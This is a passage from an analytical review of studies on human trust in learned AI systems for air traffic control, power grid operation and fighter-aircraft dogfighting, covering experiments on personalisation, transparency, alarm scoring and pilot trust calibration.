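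Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report the main experiment. Thirty-four controllers in Italy and Sweden took part, and the researchers analysed data from 32. They had far more experience than the Shannon group, with averages of 21 years in Italy and 16.5 in Sweden. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, they supervised an agent that managed the traffic and suggested a change of course whenever two aircraft were in conflict. The suggestion came from one of three models:

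- **Personal.** This copied the individual controller. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable network for each person, so they looked for patterns in each controller's solutions and built these models by hand.
- **Group.** A neural network learned from the solutions of many controllers, 720 in Italy and 1,296 for the Swedish experiment.
- **Optimised.** A reinforcement learning agent used Q-learning, without any data from controllers, to avoid conflicts with as little detour as possible.

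Only the optimised model could have discovered a strategy of its own, but it had limited scope to do so. A conventional algorithm calculated the turns by treating aircraft as if they repelled one another and the destination attracted them. The learning agent mainly adjusted how far ahead this algorithm looked and how much distance it kept between aircraft.

Controllers could accept or change a suggestion, and in Sweden they could also reject it. They rated how much they agreed with it, how similar it was to their own solution and how well they understood it. The researchers also recorded workload, response time and changes to the planned separation. The project set out to study trust, but the experiment's seven measures did not include it.

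Each controller saw two conflicts many times. Which model they agreed with most depended on the country and the conflict:

| Experiment | Separation the optimised model aimed for (nautical miles) | Advice that controllers agreed with most |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | 6.6 | Optimised |
| Italy, conflict B | 7.7 | No clear favourite |
| Sweden, conflict A | 10.7 | Personal and optimised, both ahead of group |
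| Sweden, conflict B | 10.5 | Personal and group, both ahead of optimised |

This does not necessarily contradict the Shannon result, because controllers in Italy also rated the optimised advice for conflict A as more like their own solution than the personal advice was. The personal models were based on only six solutions per conflict, and most controllers had varied which aircraft they moved or which way they turned it, so the labels "personal" and "optimised" did not reliably separate familiar from unfamiliar advice. Controllers tended to agree with whatever they thought resembled their own solution. This only weakly supports the idea of strategic conformance, because someone who likes a suggestion may rate it highly for both agreement and similarity.

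Westin and colleagues conclude that the study "demonstrated that personalization helps", which is too strong for such mixed results. The official summary, CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, makes the weaker claim that personalisation affected controllers' responses but "not in a uniform direction".

### What transparency did for controllers

MAHALO also varied how much information the controllers got about the reasons for a suggestion. The simplest display showed only the proposed course. The next added the diagram of safe and unsafe courses, and the fullest also included an explanation of the solution in words, including the distance at which the two aircraft would pass.

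Westin and colleagues expected controllers to respond better to suggestions with more explanation. They found no significant overall effect, and responses were slightly worse with more explanation. To find out why, they divided the controllers by how much separation they normally left between aircraft. When shown more explanation, those who normally left about as much as the optimised model mostly responded as well or better, while those who preferred a different distance tended to agree with the suggestions less and change them more.

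This makes sense, because the fuller displays showed clearly when the model's target distance differed from the controller's. A controller who discovers a real disagreement and acts on it has used the explanation well, even though acceptance falls. The pattern needs testing in a new experiment, because the groups had only seven or nine people each and the researchers made many comparisons.

It also matters that controllers could name what the disagreement was about, which was their preferred separation between aircraft. That preference is a number, and Westin and colleagues suggest letting each controller set it. AlphaGo had no comparable setting that could have made move 37 acceptable to Lee Sedol.

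Reading an explanation also takes effort. CORDIS notes that a controller who receives advice has to understand it and compare it with their own plan, which can increase their workload. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that the project's controllers were open to using the system but wanted to inspect its proposals before acting on them. Checking a new system's proposals is sensible, but it takes up some of the time that automation should save.

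### An electricity grid agent that asks for help

Controllers in these experiments examined every suggestion. In the control room of an electricity grid, an agent might instead make most decisions itself and alert the operator only when it predicts trouble. Marot, Donnot and colleagues organised a competition for agents of this kind, described in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021). They cite the frustration of people who played Hanabi with learned agents as a reason to consider more than an agent's performance.

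The agents ran a simulated grid in which power lines failed at random times. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, which can overload other lines and cause a blackout. To prevent this, an agent can switch lines on or off, reroute power within a substation, or change how much each power plant produces. It has more than 70,000 switching actions to choose from, so it may find solutions that operators have never tried. Marot and colleagues mention this as an advantage, because operators can add the surprising solutions that work to their own repertoire.

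An agent could also send an alarm for one of three regions of the grid when it had little confidence in its actions. To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave the imaginary operator an "attention budget" of at most 3 points. Each alarm used 1 point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day, so an agent that sent three alarms in quick succession had to wait about 16 hours before sending another.

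The organisers considered 35 minutes before a blackout the ideal time for an alarm, because the operator could then study the problem and still act. They ignored alarms less than 10 minutes or more than an hour ahead. They give the score for a valid alarm as

S = 100 · (1 − |35 − t| / 25) · F

where t is the number of minutes between the alarm and the blackout. F is 1 if the alarm names the right region and 0.67 if it does not. An agent that avoids a blackout gets 100 points, and one that fails without a valid alarm loses 200. Alarms made up 30 per cent of the total score, and the cost of running the grid the other 70.

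The reported scores do not quite fit this formula. An alarm 20 minutes before a blackout should earn at most 40 points, but two agents received 42.7 points for such an alarm. The scores do fit if one squares the fraction and then multiplies by 0.67 when the alarm names the wrong region. On that reading, the two best agents named the wrong region in eight of their nine valid alarms. Marot and colleagues also conclude that the agents were not selective enough about where and when a failure would happen.

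The winning and runner-up agents each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios. The winner sent a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four. The winner sent an average of 0.63 alarms a day, so most of its alarms did not precede a blackout. The agent may have solved those problems itself, but a real operator would still have interrupted their work for each alarm.

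Only part of each agent was learned. The winner used a neural network to predict the effect of its actions, tested promising sequences in a simulator, and sent an alarm if none relieved the overload. The runner-up relied mainly on rules and used a learned model to help decide when to send alarms.

Marot and colleagues also tested how hard it is to warn of a capable agent's failures. They added a simple alarm rule to a passive agent, which never acted, and to an active one, which searched for good actions. Out of 24 scenarios, the rule gave 14 successful warnings for the passive agent and 10 for the active one. An improved rule raised these to 21 and 13. The passive agent fails for obvious reasons, such as an uncorrected overload, while the active one solves the easy problems and fails at complicated ones. Alarms may therefore be less effective for supervising better agents.

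An alarm of this kind warns of low confidence, but an agent may be confident about an action no operator has seen before and still be wrong. KataGo, for example, would have sent no alarm during most of the ring attack. The scheme would help an operator who is willing to leave the agent alone until it sends an alarm, but not one who wants to know whether a surprising action is sound.

The competition did not measure operators' trust or acceptance, because no operator took part. The attention budget is a plausible guess about how operators respond to alarms, but real operators may lose patience sooner or ignore an alarm for the wrong region.

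### AlphaDogfight and the tests that followed

A pilot in a dogfight cannot wait even 15 seconds for advice. In 2020 the US military research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight trials, in which eight teams entered programs for simulated close combat between fighter aircraft. The winning program then won all five fights against a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course. Colonel Dan Javorsek (2022), in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, attributes the result to better aiming and better decisions.

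Five wins against one pilot are a small sample. A program with a 45 per cent chance of losing each fight would still win all five about one time in 20. The trials measured the program's performance, but not whether pilots would trust it to fly an aircraft with them aboard.

Javorsek describes the design lessons as a trade-off. Programs that follow fixed rules are very predictable but never do anything new. Deep reinforcement learning has a high potential for new tactics, but people can explain very little of what it does. He favours hybrids that combine learning with rules, which offer some novelty and some explanation. This is an engineer's judgement, and he gives no measurements of novelty or explainability.

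The trials were part of the Air Combat Evolution programme, which moved the agents from simulators to real aircraft. The agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16. TWZ's *Skunk Works Tests Sees AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* mentions a dogfight between the X-62A and another F-16. The programme aims to have the machine do the close-in flying while the pilot directs the wider battle.

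### Measuring a pilot's trust

Researchers also use this division of work to measure trust. They give pilots a second task, such as managing the mission, and track their eye movements to see how they divide their attention. A pilot who trusts the machine should spend more time on the second task and less time checking the flying. According to I-Connect007's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, Air Force test pilots made many such flights at the University of Iowa in two-seat L-29 jets, with sensors that recorded their physical responses.

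The method has a clear advantage over a questionnaire because it records what pilots do during the flight, but glances are ambiguous. A pilot may look away from the flying because they trust the machine or because the second task is too demanding, and may watch closely out of distrust or curiosity. Heart rate is also ambiguous when the aircraft is turning hard.

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (2022) examined, with nine evaluation pilots, whether such indicators can be calculated during a dogfight. The indicators would measure how much a pilot trusts the machine. To judge whether that trust is too high or too low, researchers also need to know how good the machine is.

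*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a method, from research by Okamura and Yamada, for combining the two. The method uses three probabilities of success: the machine's, the pilot's if they do the task themselves, and the pilot's estimate of the machine's.

Overtrust: estimate > pilot > machine

Undertrust: estimate < pilot < machine

Suppose a pilot would win 60 per cent of fights and the machine 80 per cent. A pilot who thinks the machine would win only 50 per cent undertrusts it and will take over when they should not. A pilot who thinks it would win 95 per cent overtrusts it, but this is not an error under the rule, because leaving the machine in control is still the right choice. They may nevertheless watch it less closely than they should.

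Taylor's company, SoarTech, designed a helmet display to correct such errors. It shows whether the machine classifies its position as offensive or defensive, warns of hard turns, and estimates the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. A separate program makes this estimate from results in similar situations, so the estimate does not have to repeat the flying agent's mistakes. Pilots who tried the display in virtual reality found the offensive/defensive indicator useful. The estimate proved hard to compute, and the turn warning was not fully working. The machine also reassessed the fight several times a second, too fast for a person to follow. Taylor points out that a display meant to calibrate trust must sometimes lower the pilot's trust in the machine.

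In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention during real combat manoeuvres. With it, pilots did better at their other tasks, reported a lower workload and trusted the machine more. These gains are useful, but the machine was only simulated, and higher average trust does not show that pilots could tell a sound manoeuvre from a bad one.

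### What pilots have accepted

Pilots have accepted machines that do a familiar job well. In 2017 flight tests, a system called Death Claw took over the last part of aiming an aircraft's gun, and according to Javorsek all the pilots' comments were positive. They knew what it was for and could see whether the gun was on target.

Pilots also seem to care how a machine flies. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) examined the system that pulls an F-16 up when it is about to hit the ground. The analysis found that test pilots' trust depended partly on whether the escape manoeuvre matched how pilots prefer to fly and whether the system stepped in only when needed. This resembles the controllers' preference for their own solutions, although engineers designed the manoeuvre instead of having a program learn it.

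More recent work involves pilots earlier. Defense One (2026) reports on the Have Remy project, in which Air Force pilots helped Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works train AI models for evasive manoeuvres and saw how the technology might help them. Pilots who help train a system may understand better what it can do, but they may also become more attached to it, so their opinion cannot replace a test of its reliability.

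Research on pilots' trust is still a small part of the military's work on AI. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) found that few US military research programmes on autonomy and AI studied trust in human-machine teams directly. Most tried to build trust into the system by making it more transparent or reliable.

### Time, checking and the cost of error

These occupations differ in how long a person has to judge an unfamiliar decision and what they can do in that time.

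| Setting | Time to judge a decision | Ways to check it | Possible cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Minutes in a game, days afterwards | Read out the likely replies | A lost game |
| Air traffic control | 15 seconds in the Shannon experiment | Project both courses and measure the distance | A collision |
| Electricity grid | About 35 minutes after a well-timed alarm | Simulate the effect on every line | A blackout |
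| Dogfight | Seconds or less | Watch the result | The aircraft and its pilot |

Air traffic controllers and grid operators can often check the effect of a decision without understanding how the machine reached it. If two aircraft will pass eight miles apart, the solution is safe for those two, however odd it looks. A grid operator can simulate a switching action and see whether any line overloads. These checks are incomplete, because another aircraft may enter the sector or a second line may fail, but they cover the most urgent question. Nobody had a comparable check for move 37. Designers of tools for controllers and grid operators may therefore gain more from providing a quick, independent way to test a proposal than from explaining the network behind it.

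A fighter pilot has no time for this, so they have to decide before the fight how far to trust the machine, based on its record and their experience of flying with it. Javorsek doubts that the Air Force can build such a record quickly. He cites an estimate that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles to show that it is at least as trustworthy as a human driver. By the rule of thumb for unbroken runs of success, driving that far without a failure would show that the failure rate is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles. Carmakers gather their mileage with a person ready to take over, whereas the Air Force had one or two test aircraft. Javorsek therefore wants ordinary squadrons to fly with simpler pilot aids first, and to count the hours between the times a pilot has to intervene.

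### Which results from games hold for operators

The studies with operators are hard to compare with those on games, because few of them combined real professionals with a system that had learned its own strategy:

| Study | People | System | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westin, Shannon experiment | 16 controllers, including three trainees | Replays of human solutions | Acceptance, agreement, response time |
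| Westin and colleagues, MAHALO | 32 controllers | Partly learned | Acceptance, agreement, understanding, workload |
| Marot and colleagues | None | Partly learned | Grid operation, timing of alarms |
| AlphaDogfight final | One pilot, as the opponent | Learned | Fights won |
| Smith and Schnell | Pilots in flight | Simulated | Trust, attention, workload, task performance |

The preference for familiar partners has the best support. Hanabi players preferred an agent that followed human conventions even though it scored no better, and the Shannon controllers preferred their own solutions even though their colleagues' also worked. The preference was stronger among experienced Hanabi players. Westin likewise found the clearest benefits of conformance among experts, but the groups of trainees and experts were small and took part in separate experiments.

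MAHALO also found, as the game studies did, that more explanation does not reliably lead to a better response. But it asked controllers whether they understood each suggestion, while the Atari experiments tested whether people could predict an agent's behaviour or recognise its goal. Lay observers were often confident but wrong on such tests, so the controllers' ratings cannot show how well they understood the system.

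Policy summaries helped lay observers choose between game agents more than most explanations did, and grandmasters learned to find some of AlphaZero's moves by studying examples. The studies of controllers, pilots and grid agents used neither method. Summaries might suit pilots, who need to know before a fight how a machine usually behaves. Controllers could study unusual solutions away from live traffic, as chess players study a program's moves before a tournament.

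The air traffic experiments also did not test the hardest part of the problem, which is whether professionals would catch a bad suggestion from a system that was usually right. Controllers at Shannon had been told that all the advice would work, and MAHALO's optimised model always aimed for more than the required five miles. To find out, researchers would have to mix sound but strange solutions with faulty ones and record which ones controllers accept, which they could do safely in a simulator.

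In combat, the machine also faces an opponent who wants it to fail. An enemy air force would have good reason to look for a weakness like the one the ring attack exploited in KataGo.
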